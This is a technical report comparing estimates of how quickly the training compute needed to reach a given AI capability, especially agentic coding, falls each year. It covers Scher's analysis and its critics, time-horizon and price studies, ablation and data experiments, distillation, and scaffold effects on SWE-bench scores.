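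| Index level | Models on the line | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17 |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26 |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16 |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2 |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11 |

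The median decline across all levels is 16-fold a year, which means the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, weighting each level by his own judgement, and got 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60. His overall estimate, after considering other studies, is about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

The neighbouring levels of 45 and 50 show how unstable the method is. At level 45, the fitted line falls about 330-fold in a little under seven months, which extrapolates to 30,000-fold over a year. Level 50 has only two models, released five weeks apart, and the later one used about 7 percent less compute. Scher gave level 50 no weight, but without level 45, his headline weighted mean would be about 25 times a year instead of 57. The median doesn't have this problem, because an extreme slope counts no more than any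 other.

Errors in the compute estimates also inflate the estimated decline. A model is more likely to look like the most efficient at its level if Epoch AI has underestimated its compute, while models with overestimated compute usually drop out of the trend line. An early version of Scher's analysis estimated a decline of about 200 times a year because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models. He corrected them and checked others by hand, but smaller errors are hard to find.

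### A check with two Qwen models

As a check on the trend, Scher compared two models for which Alibaba has published the necessary figures. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. He added 10 percent for post-training, probably more than Alibaba used:

1.1 × 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, he used 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. This is a little above the 6.5 × 10^23 calculated earlier for its base training and matches 3.3 billion active parameters with the same 10 percent added. The fall in compute is

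(8.6 × 10^24) / (7.8 × 10^23) ≈ 11

The newer model came out about 7.5 months later and scored higher, so the catch-up rate is

11^(12/7.5) ≈ 46 times per year

If the fall is rounded to tenfold, the rate is about 40 times a year. An 11-fold fall would take 7.1 months at 57 times a year and 10.4 months at 16 times a year. This pair of models therefore fits Scher's higher figure better, but he chose them partly because both were among the most efficient of their time. Another pair could easily give a lower rate.

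The newer model is a reasoning model and produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. Scher estimates that these tests would cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. This 11-fold increase happens to be close to the factor saved in training. Prices vary a good deal between providers, and he expects that the newer model costs them less per token to run. Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the two base models also performed about equally on a separate set of tests.

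### Objections and replies

In the public discussion of Scher's post, one critic argued that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 largely determined the result. Their developers had reportedly used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of equal capability would look much more efficient. The critic wanted separate estimates for catching up with such models and with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

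Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The weighted mean fell from a 57-fold to a 44-fold decline per year, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim that these two models were the main cause, but still thought the change in the mean was large, given that one model probably caused it. Scher had noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same index level with far less compute, a difference that a week's progress in methods can't explain.

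Scher also ran a leave-one-out test. For each level, he removed each model from the line in turn, worked out which models now belonged on it, and fitted it again. The yearly rate stayed between 8 and 13 times at level 15, but ranged from 9 to about 17,000 times at level 40. The lower ends of these ranges are more informative. Of the nine levels that he gave any weight, only level 10 fell below about 8 times a year when he removed a single model. One outlier is therefore unlikely to have turned a rate of 3 into a rate of 16, but the test gives little support to the highest figures.

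Other possible errors affect many models at once, so a leave-one-out test can't detect them. Developers increasingly train models to do well on known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both would make newer models look more capable than they are, and Scher accepted these as important limitations. The index also includes newer kinds of tests, such as using tools over many steps, that hardly anyone was training models for in 2023. Artificial Analysis had only estimated the scores of some older models, but Scher thought this mattered little because models released since July 2024 gave similar rates.

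The two also disagreed about whether to count gains from reasoning. The critic argued that training compute used to be a good measure of the resources a capability required, but that reasoning models shift part of that requirement to each use. Scher compared reasoning to earlier changes in model design, which everyone counts as progress. He added that the cost of use is often too small to matter when the concern is misuse, and cited a study in which each successful software exploit cost about $24. The critic replied that the difference matters for work people currently pay for.

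Scher's choice suits a cap on training runs, because such a cap doesn't limit the compute used to run a model. But the resulting rate is a poor measure of how quickly the ability becomes cheap to use.

Missing data on closed models may bias the estimates in either direction. The analysis had no compute figure for OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Including it would have made the estimated decline at that level less steep. Even so, the critic agreed that a threefold yearly decline is too low an estimate for catch-up.

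### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher published a forecast that others could check, because two people can agree on the data and still expect different results. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted the minimum compute needed to score 65 a year later, and the critic responded with a forecast for the same target.

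| Forecaster | Least compute for a score of 65 by September 29, 2026 | 80 percent interval | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 |
| The critic | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13 |

The date has passed, but the current index can't be used to settle the question because its scale has changed. When Artificial Analysis published *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* in September 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 53. No model reached 65 on the new scale, although DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had exceeded that score on the old one a year earlier.

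Someone could still resolve the forecasts by running small recent models through the ten benchmarks of the 2025 version. Using DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the new version as the target would be easier but would test a different mix of abilities. Either method would also require a reliable estimate of the winning model's training compute.

A model with 3 billion active parameters would reach Scher's central figure after about 11 trillion training tokens and the critic's after about 17 trillion. Both are well below the amounts Nvidia used for Nemotron-3 Nano and Alibaba used for Qwen3. A run of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the estimate for Qwen3-30B-A3B's base training, would fall within both intervals. Because the forecasts overlap so much, most plausible results would not show whose view was better.

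### Estimates from task length and price

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software or AI research, so the time horizon reflects agentic coding more closely than a general index does.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a rate of progress from these horizons. They assume that

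growth of horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth from better methods)

where growth is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor and γ is the effect of compute alone. From the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, they estimated γ at 0.454, meaning that a 1 percent increase in compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45 percent.

METR's updated figures, reported by Tadepalli, illustrate the calculation. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 196 days, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.29 per year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.84, the combined growth from compute and better methods. Training compute for the largest models grew by a factor of about 4.5 a year, or 1.50 on the logarithmic scale. Subtracting that leaves 1.34 for better methods, a factor of about 3.8 a year. Whitfill and colleagues got 1.265, a factor of 3.5 a year, from their own selection of models, with a 95 percent interval of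 about 2 to 37.

The estimate depends heavily on the period chosen. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days. If γ and the growth of compute were the same as over the longer period, better methods would reduce the compute needed to reach a given horizon by a factor of about 16 a year. Varying only the doubling time within METR's interval gives factors from 7 to 41. The calculation is rough because Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ from just two model families and had to infer the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

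The horizon method includes post-training, which the 2024 study of text prediction left out. But it estimates frontier progress, meaning how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match today's best models. It doesn't track the smaller models that later reach an old horizon, so it may miss much of the compute saved by distillation.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of using models instead of training them. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, for April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how this cost changed over time at a fixed score. Their main analysis covers models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones.

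For SWE-bench Verified, the cost fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, or 3.3 after Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of cheaper hardware. This is the only estimate here that uses coding scores alone, but it has 13 data points and a 90 percent interval of 0.5 to 23. Gundlach and colleagues say the data are consistent with no progress. They also could not calculate a separate rate for open models on this benchmark, because Epoch AI had tested almost none of them. Some of the 3.3-fold fall may therefore come from companies cutting their profit margins.

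They had more data on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on competition mathematics. Prices for open models, which should follow costs more closely, also fell by a factor of a little over 3 a year on both after adjustment for hardware. The rate varied greatly with ability. Among all models, not just open ones, prices in the highest range of GPQA scores fell by a factor of 31 a year before any adjustment for hardware, compared with 1.7 in the lowest range.

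A fall in the cost of using a model doesn't imply an equal fall in training compute. If developers increase parameters and training text in proportion, training compute grows with the square of model size. A model 3.3 times smaller would then need about 11 times less compute to train. If they train every size on the same amount of text, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, the saving is only 3.3-fold. Reasoning also complicates the comparison, since a model can take little compute to train but a lot to use.

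### Which estimate fits agentic coding

| Estimate | Fall per year | Interval or range | Ability | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3 | 1.5–64 | Predicting text | Base training compute |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 | 1–50 | 38 benchmarks | Training compute, most capable models |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | 10 | 2–400 | 38 benchmarks | Least training compute |
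| MIRI, median | 16 | 2–30,000 | Index of ten benchmarks | Least training compute |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 57 | 2–30,000 | Index of ten benchmarks | Least training compute |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 2–37 | Length of tasks, mostly software | Training compute, most capable models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3.3 | 0.5–23 | SWE-bench Verified | Cost of use, without hardware gains |

The ranges for the direct method and for Scher's analysis show the spread across capability levels, while most of the others are statistical intervals. The central estimates also measure different things. Those near 3 mostly cover older models, frontier progress or the cost of use. Those of 10 and above track the least training compute needed to reach a fixed capability level, mostly since 2023, and include gains from distillation and reasoning.

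Estimates that combine the evidence also differ. Epoch AI's review puts progress at about 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Tadepalli's baseline is 0.92 on the logarithmic scale, or 2.5 times a year. But that paper is about how efficiently AI models run, so it gives half the weight to prices and doesn't use Scher's estimate. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence against fast catch-up in training.

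Of these estimates, Scher's median of 16 times a year best matches the rate needed for a compute cap. It measures the catch-up rate as defined earlier, includes post-trained models and doesn't depend on the extreme result at level 45. It is also close to the slower rates calculated from coding scores alone, such as the 15 times a year between DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Qwen3-Coder-Next.

A general capability index is an imperfect substitute for a coding benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. If developers have concentrated on coding, the compute needed to reach a given coding score may have fallen faster than the compute needed to reach a given average across many tests. Time horizons avoid part of this problem, and their faster growth since 2023 also suggests a decline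 well above threefold a year.

The studies behind these figures share much of their data, which makes the agreement between them weaker evidence. Scher, Ho and colleagues, and Whitfill and colleagues all rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, as do most of the comparisons with closed models in the release record. If those estimates are too high for the older closed models, all of these rates could overstate the yearly decline.

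## Experiments on why less compute is needed

The estimates in the previous section measure how fast the compute needed for a given score falls, but they don't explain why. The cause matters because it affects whether the fall can continue. A published improvement to a model's design helps every later developer, while distillation requires someone to have trained a stronger model first. Researchers have isolated some of the causes by retraining models with one factor changed. These experiments mostly cover architectures, training methods and data. There is less evidence on reinforcement learning and distillation, though both probably contributed more to recent coding agents.

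### Removing one innovation at a time

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated that the compute needed fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations caused this fall. They trained a small Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and then replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. These components included the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the method for tracking word order. The group measured how much compute each version took to reach a fixed loss. If the version with the older component needed 1.5 times as much compute, the innovation was worth a factor of 1.5.

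Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and some made almost no difference. The group also compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the complete modern model would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but it needed only 7.9 times less. The gains overlap, so multiplying separately published improvements overstates the total.

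The group did not test mixtures of experts, better datasets or better tokenization. Including published estimates for these brings the total reduction in compute to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold reduction.

### Savings that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by training each architecture at several sizes. In every case, the loss followed a curve of the form

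loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's loss therefore falls faster, and its advantage grows with compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to

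C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. A Transformer with several old components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so replacing those components saves roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

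The other change that matters more at larger scale is in how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used a model named Chinchilla to show that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones.

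At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget that the study uses for 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes together | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. The total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year. The original estimate is 6.5 times as large as this total, and the gap might come from better data or from innovations that the group missed.

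These totals are much less certain than the measurements behind them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) takes the result seriously but objects that the group extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The November 2025 version of the study gave a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. The finding that the two changes account for most of the gain is more certain than the total, because it held in all of the group's sensitivity tests.

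### What this implies for small models

At 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have reduced the compute needed only 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, less than the 32-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of faster chips. They conclude that developers with large budgets gained far more from new methods than developers with small budgets did.

However, the models this study calls small are much smaller than the small models in the release records. The study's Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 3 billion active parameters and took an estimated 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 40 times the study's compute budget for 2023. The finding therefore applies to someone training a model on a few graphics cards, but hardly to a company training models as large as Alibaba's.

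It also explains little of the fall in compute since 2024, because both large changes came earlier. The study shows how much measured progress depends on which older model is used for comparison. One example is a series of ever larger mixtures of experts, each assumed to be twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so yearly progress by that comparison is zero. A catch-up rate for coding compares recent models with slightly older ones, so gains over LSTMs are mostly irrelevant to it.

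Mixtures of experts probably contributed to recent catch-up, but by less than the release records imply. The clearest case in those records is the sparse Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose estimated compute is about a ninth of Qwen3.5-27B's. But the dense model from the sparse model's own, newer generation scored almost four points higher than it did, so some of the saving came at the expense of ability.

Developers also train small open models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba used more than 1,100 tokens per parameter for Qwen3-32B. The extra training improves a small model, which is cheaper to run than a larger one. A developer who cared only about training compute could probably reach the same score with a larger model, less text and fewer FLOP.

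### Better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared improvements in data with improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models using different combinations of the two. The oldest collection, with about 9 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the newest filtered a far larger part of the web, using software trained to predict which text would improve a model.

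Patel and Han tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, equivalent to 1.51-fold a year over six years, and the newest model recipe reduced it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year. Together, the two reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, but fully independent gains would have multiplied to 44-fold. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, though these figures suggest considerable overlap.

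The results may not carry over to coding agents. Patel and Han used no synthetic data or coding tests, and they expect careful filtering to matter less for larger models, which have room for more text of mixed quality. Their most varied collection, the Pile, did worse than the simple Reddit one, probably because its computer code, patents and medical papers helped little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The ranking could easily be different on a coding test.

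Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* compares training on ordinary web pages with training on pages that a model had rewritten into clean, structured text. The rewritten pages raised the score from 54.4 to 63.1 on EvalPlus and from 36.0 to 48.4 on MultiPL-E, both tests of writing short programs. On CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about code, the score rose by less than two points. The rewriting model was the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, so the improvement counts both as better data and, in the broad sense, as distillation. Any estimate of how much each contributed depends partly on how one separates the two.

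### Reinforcement learning and specialist models

Reinforcement learning has no comparable series of controlled experiments. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out but cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the change from conventional to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in base-training compute would have. The change also made the models more expensive to run.

To make Qwen3-Coder-Next, Alibaba first trained several specialist models from the same fine-tuned model, for web development, the tool formats of different coding programs, self-contained programming questions and software engineering. It trained the software-engineering model by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests. As that model's scores improved, its average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns, so part of the gain required more compute to run the model.

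Alibaba then distilled the specialists into one model. They had all started from the same model, so this step combined their skills rather than compressing a large model into a small one. A developer can do this without access to a stronger model, though it has to train each specialist. The technical report gives no measurements for this step, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the final score.

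### What distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects evidence on distillation from stronger models. Its most detailed example is DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs DeepSeek used to train several Qwen2.5 models. The table adds estimates of base-training compute, on the assumption that Alibaba trained every size of Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens. AIME and MATH are sets of math problems, and GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier.

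| Model | Base training compute | Saving compared with R1 | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | – | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | None | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.2-fold | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.4-fold | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 20-fold | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

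The training itself took little compute. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. One pass through them takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP for the largest student, or 0.02 percent of the compute used to train its base model.

The compute saved by distillation depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent on GPQA. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced base-training compute several-fold for GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude for MATH, and finds this difference suspicious. One plausible reason is that a small model can learn a method for solving math problems more easily than it can store a lot of scientific knowledge.

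Agentic coding seems closer to GPQA in this respect, since Song and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student scored far below their 32-billion-parameter one. Evidently, a small student cannot use the recordings to learn everything its teacher does.

For broader ability, Epoch AI relies on less direct evidence. For example, it says Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, which means a sixth of the compute for models of equal size. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the saving from distillation, because Ai2 had also improved other things. *Olmo 3* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that its reasoning model was "narrowing the gap" to the best open-weight models of similar scale. If the model didn't fully match them, the saving at equal ability was less than sixfold.

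The other example is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by how fast they run, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that require recalling facts.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this that distillation can produce a broadly capable model with several times less compute, but probably not with ten times less. It doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher would keep the same range of abilities. Larger savings are possible for a narrow skill, although a student trained for particular benchmarks may do worse on other tasks. Distillation also doesn't replace reinforcement learning, because a model that has to work in many environments usually needs practice in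 them.

Distillation alone might explain the roughly 4- to 9-fold difference in training compute between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Much of the estimated 63-fold fall from Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have other causes, unless coding is a narrow enough skill for distillation to reduce compute by much more.

### The dispute over what to count

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steve Byrnes argues that better learning methods explain little of the progress people attribute to them. Leaving aside the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks they have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He considers better data important but doesn't know how much training compute it saves. His strongest claim for distillation is about the cost of using models. That cost falls about threefold a year at a fixed quality, which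 he attributes mainly to small models learning from ever better large ones.

Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He guesses that this 600-fold fall comes from multiplying four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better, 5 from learning methods and 8 from data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP required. By his estimate, they reduce it 40-fold in total, or 1.7-fold a year, which is close to the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured over a similar period.

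Several commenters thought he underrated new methods. One listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the ablation study had not tested, including an optimiser that the commenter thought gave about a twofold gain. A member of the study's team replied that these were important but that the study's scope ended in 2023.

The commenter also argued that distillation saves compute only once, when developers first adopt it, and adds nothing to the catch-up rate after that because small models then improve at the same pace as large ones. Byrnes answered with two imaginary developers. Alice distills Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters. Bob distills the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion and gets the same scores, because his better teacher makes up for his smaller student. In that case, the size needed for a given score keeps falling as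 long as teachers improve. The commenter accepted this for a student of fixed size.

In the MIRI analysis that produced the estimates of 16 and 57 times a year, Scher calls it "unprincipled" to exclude distilled models, because developers will normally use existing models to train later ones, whether by generating data, distilling, or having the models help with research. He allows an exception where developers lose access to those models, and mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. Rohin Shah, the critic who debated the analysis with him, thought Scher's rate was too high as a measure of improvement in methods. But he agreed that studies of base training alone miss distillation and post-training, and so give estimates that are too low.

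Byrnes and Scher are largely answering different questions. Byrnes wants to know how much learning methods have improved, so he separates out distillation. Scher is right to include it, because a catch-up rate measures how little compute a developer needs with the models available today. But a rate that includes distillation is a poor guide to future compute needs if the supply of teacher models changes.

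### If stronger teachers stopped appearing

Suppose the catch-up rate r is the product of two yearly factors, q from better teachers and s from everything else. If no stronger teachers appear, and students have already learned what they can from the existing ones, q becomes 1 and the rate falls from r to s. The table shows three possible combinations of q and s when r is 16, Scher's median.

| Assumption | q | Rate without better teachers (s) | Time for a hundredfold fall |
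|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation saves compute only once | 1 | 16 | 1.7 years |
| Better teachers provide half the progress, on a logarithmic scale | 4 | 4 | 3.3 years |
| Only the combined gain that Patel and Han measured remains | 10 | 1.6 | 10 years |

The top row follows from the commenter's objection to Byrnes, but the coding experiments are evidence against it. Agents built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept improving as newer teachers appeared, probably in part because of those teachers. The bottom row seems too pessimistic because it does not account for reinforcement learning. DeepSWE improved without a teacher, and Alibaba's specialists also learned from test results. The answer is probably somewhere in between, though no experiment has yet measured q.

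The rate at which required compute falls would not drop immediately. Open-weight teachers would remain available, and developers would still have recordings to collect and select, as they did long after Qwen2.5 was released. Progress from better teachers would last longest for scores well below the best available teacher's.

Rivals would lose more help if no stronger model existed than if its developer withheld it. A withheld model can't supply training data, but rivals may still learn that something is possible and roughly how it works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Seven months after its release, academics with only a general idea of its design had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. It scored 80.3 percent on a standard test, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2, with about half the estimated compute.

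## Whether equal scores mean equal ability

The catch-up rates from the release records are calculated as if models with the same score on SWE-bench Verified had equal ability. But a weaker model can match a stronger one's score if it had a better scaffold, used more compute on each task or saw some of the answers in training. Small open models do somewhat worse relative to closed models on new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. Their real lag is probably two to four months longer than the seven to eleven months in the release records, which lowers the yearly rates considerably.

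### Different scaffolds

On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI replaced the scaffold and token limits for its own runs of SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. The same models scored significantly higher. The new scaffold offers a command line and two file-editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, because other developers often adopt these. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

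Most of the closed models in the release records got their scores with the scaffolds available at the time, and the open models that matched them came later. GPT-4o's score of 33.2 percent, from August 2024, is the most doubtful. A 2026 scaffold would probably raise it, possibly above the scores of some fine-tuned models that passed it in 2025.

Running every model in the same simple scaffold causes a different problem. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) compares developers' own scores with those on the official SWE-bench leaderboard, which uses mini-SWE-agent. The table adds two closed models from the leaderboard results that Willison published.

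| Model | Developer's score | Leaderboard score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 72.8% | 4.4 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 68.0% | 56.4% | 11.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.4% | 26% | 36 |

Devstral Small 2 is 9 points behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the developers' figures and 16 points behind on the leaderboard. Mavrin also compares the 60.7 percent that OpenAI published for gpt-oss-20b with the leaderboard score of 26 percent. That score is for the larger gpt-oss-120b, and Mavrin assumed that the smaller model would do no better.

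The logs show a major reason for the low score. gpt-oss-120b tried 860 times to edit files with apply_patch, a tool that OpenAI had evidently trained it to use but that the scaffold didn't have. To find other such tools, Mavrin gave the model pieces of reasoning from earlier runs and recorded which tools it tried to use when offered none. With a new scaffold that had these tools and used the message format from the model's training, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4 percent (95 percent interval 56.2 to 64.8). Mavrin restarted attempts that ran out of context, so this wasn't strictly one attempt per task, but the result still makes it much more credible that gpt-oss-20b nearly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in under six months.

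A shared scaffold can therefore understate the ability of a model trained with other tools. For a compute cap, a model's score in a scaffold that suits it is more relevant, since anyone who wants to use the model seriously can build such a scaffold. This makes the developers' own figures the better ones to use, provided the closed model also had a good scaffold.

Even a single developer's scores for the same model can change. Alibaba listed Qwen3.5-27B at 72.4 percent when it came out and at 75.0 percent in a later table, a difference of 13 tasks. Both scores match Claude Sonnet 4, so the lag stays the same. But the half-point margin used in the release records to define a match is much smaller than this 2.6-point difference.

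The largest scaffold effect claimed for a small open model is hard to check. An independent researcher wrote on Alibaba Cloud's page for Qwen3.6-27B that the unmodified model scored 67.8 percent with mini-SWE-agent and 90.0 percent with custom software. The researcher reported 88.0 percent for the custom software without retries and repairs to the test environment. The researcher published the patches but kept an important part of the software secret. A score of 90 percent is also suspiciously high for this benchmark, because many of its tasks are faulty.

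### More compute for each task

A developer can also raise a score by having the model attempt each task several times and submitting the most promising patch. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once in five. The real gain is smaller because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks every time. AI Productivity's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Tops SWE-rebench at Pass@5 With Only 3B Active Parameters* reports that on SWE-rebench, a benchmark with recent tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 40.0 percent of the tasks in single attempts and 64.6 percent at least once in five attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 51.7 to 58.3 percent. With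 a perfect way of choosing among five patches, the small open model would have beaten the closed one.

No method can always pick a correct patch from several attempts, because whoever chooses doesn't have the hidden tests. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) drew ten patches per task and used an automatic procedure to select one. With mini-SWE-agent, this gave the open model Devstral Small 2 a score of 62.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.4 percent on the leaderboard. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 58.0 percent with the same procedure. Devstral cost $1.53 per task and Gemini $1.52. Meta's open model CWM reportedly rose from about 54 to 65 percent with repeated attempts and selection.

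Ten attempts with Devstral Small 2 used about 15 million tokens per task, nearly all of them input. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes

2 × (24 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^6) ≈ 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP

The true figure is much lower, because an agent rereads the same text at every step and the software can reuse stored results. Even at the higher figure, ten attempts at all 500 tasks would take 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, under 0.03 percent of the model's training compute if Mistral used at least 10 trillion tokens. Users would have to run about 2 million tasks, with ten attempts at each, to match the training compute.

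Someone with a few important tasks can therefore make up for a smaller training run by running the model more times on each one. For a company with millions of routine tasks, the cost of the extra runs could exceed what it saved on training. A score from ten attempts is as relevant as a score from one when assessing what a model trained under a compute cap can do.

Longer reasoning can also raise a model's score without further training. In Mavrin's scaffold, gpt-oss-20b scored 53.3 percent at the medium reasoning setting and 60.4 percent at the high one. The first score is above that of the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second is close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released four months after the updated 3.5.

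A user complained on Qwen's page for Qwen3.8-27B that Alibaba had set the model's default reasoning to "xhigh" without telling anyone. The user said this improved the published scores, and that Alibaba left out how many tokens and how much time the model needed. Another user replied that the comparison was fair because Claude Opus 4.6 had also run at its maximum setting. The complaint about tokens and time is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. A third user objected that Qwen3.8-27B beat Opus 4.6 only on Alibaba's own benchmarks, which would be a more serious problem if true.

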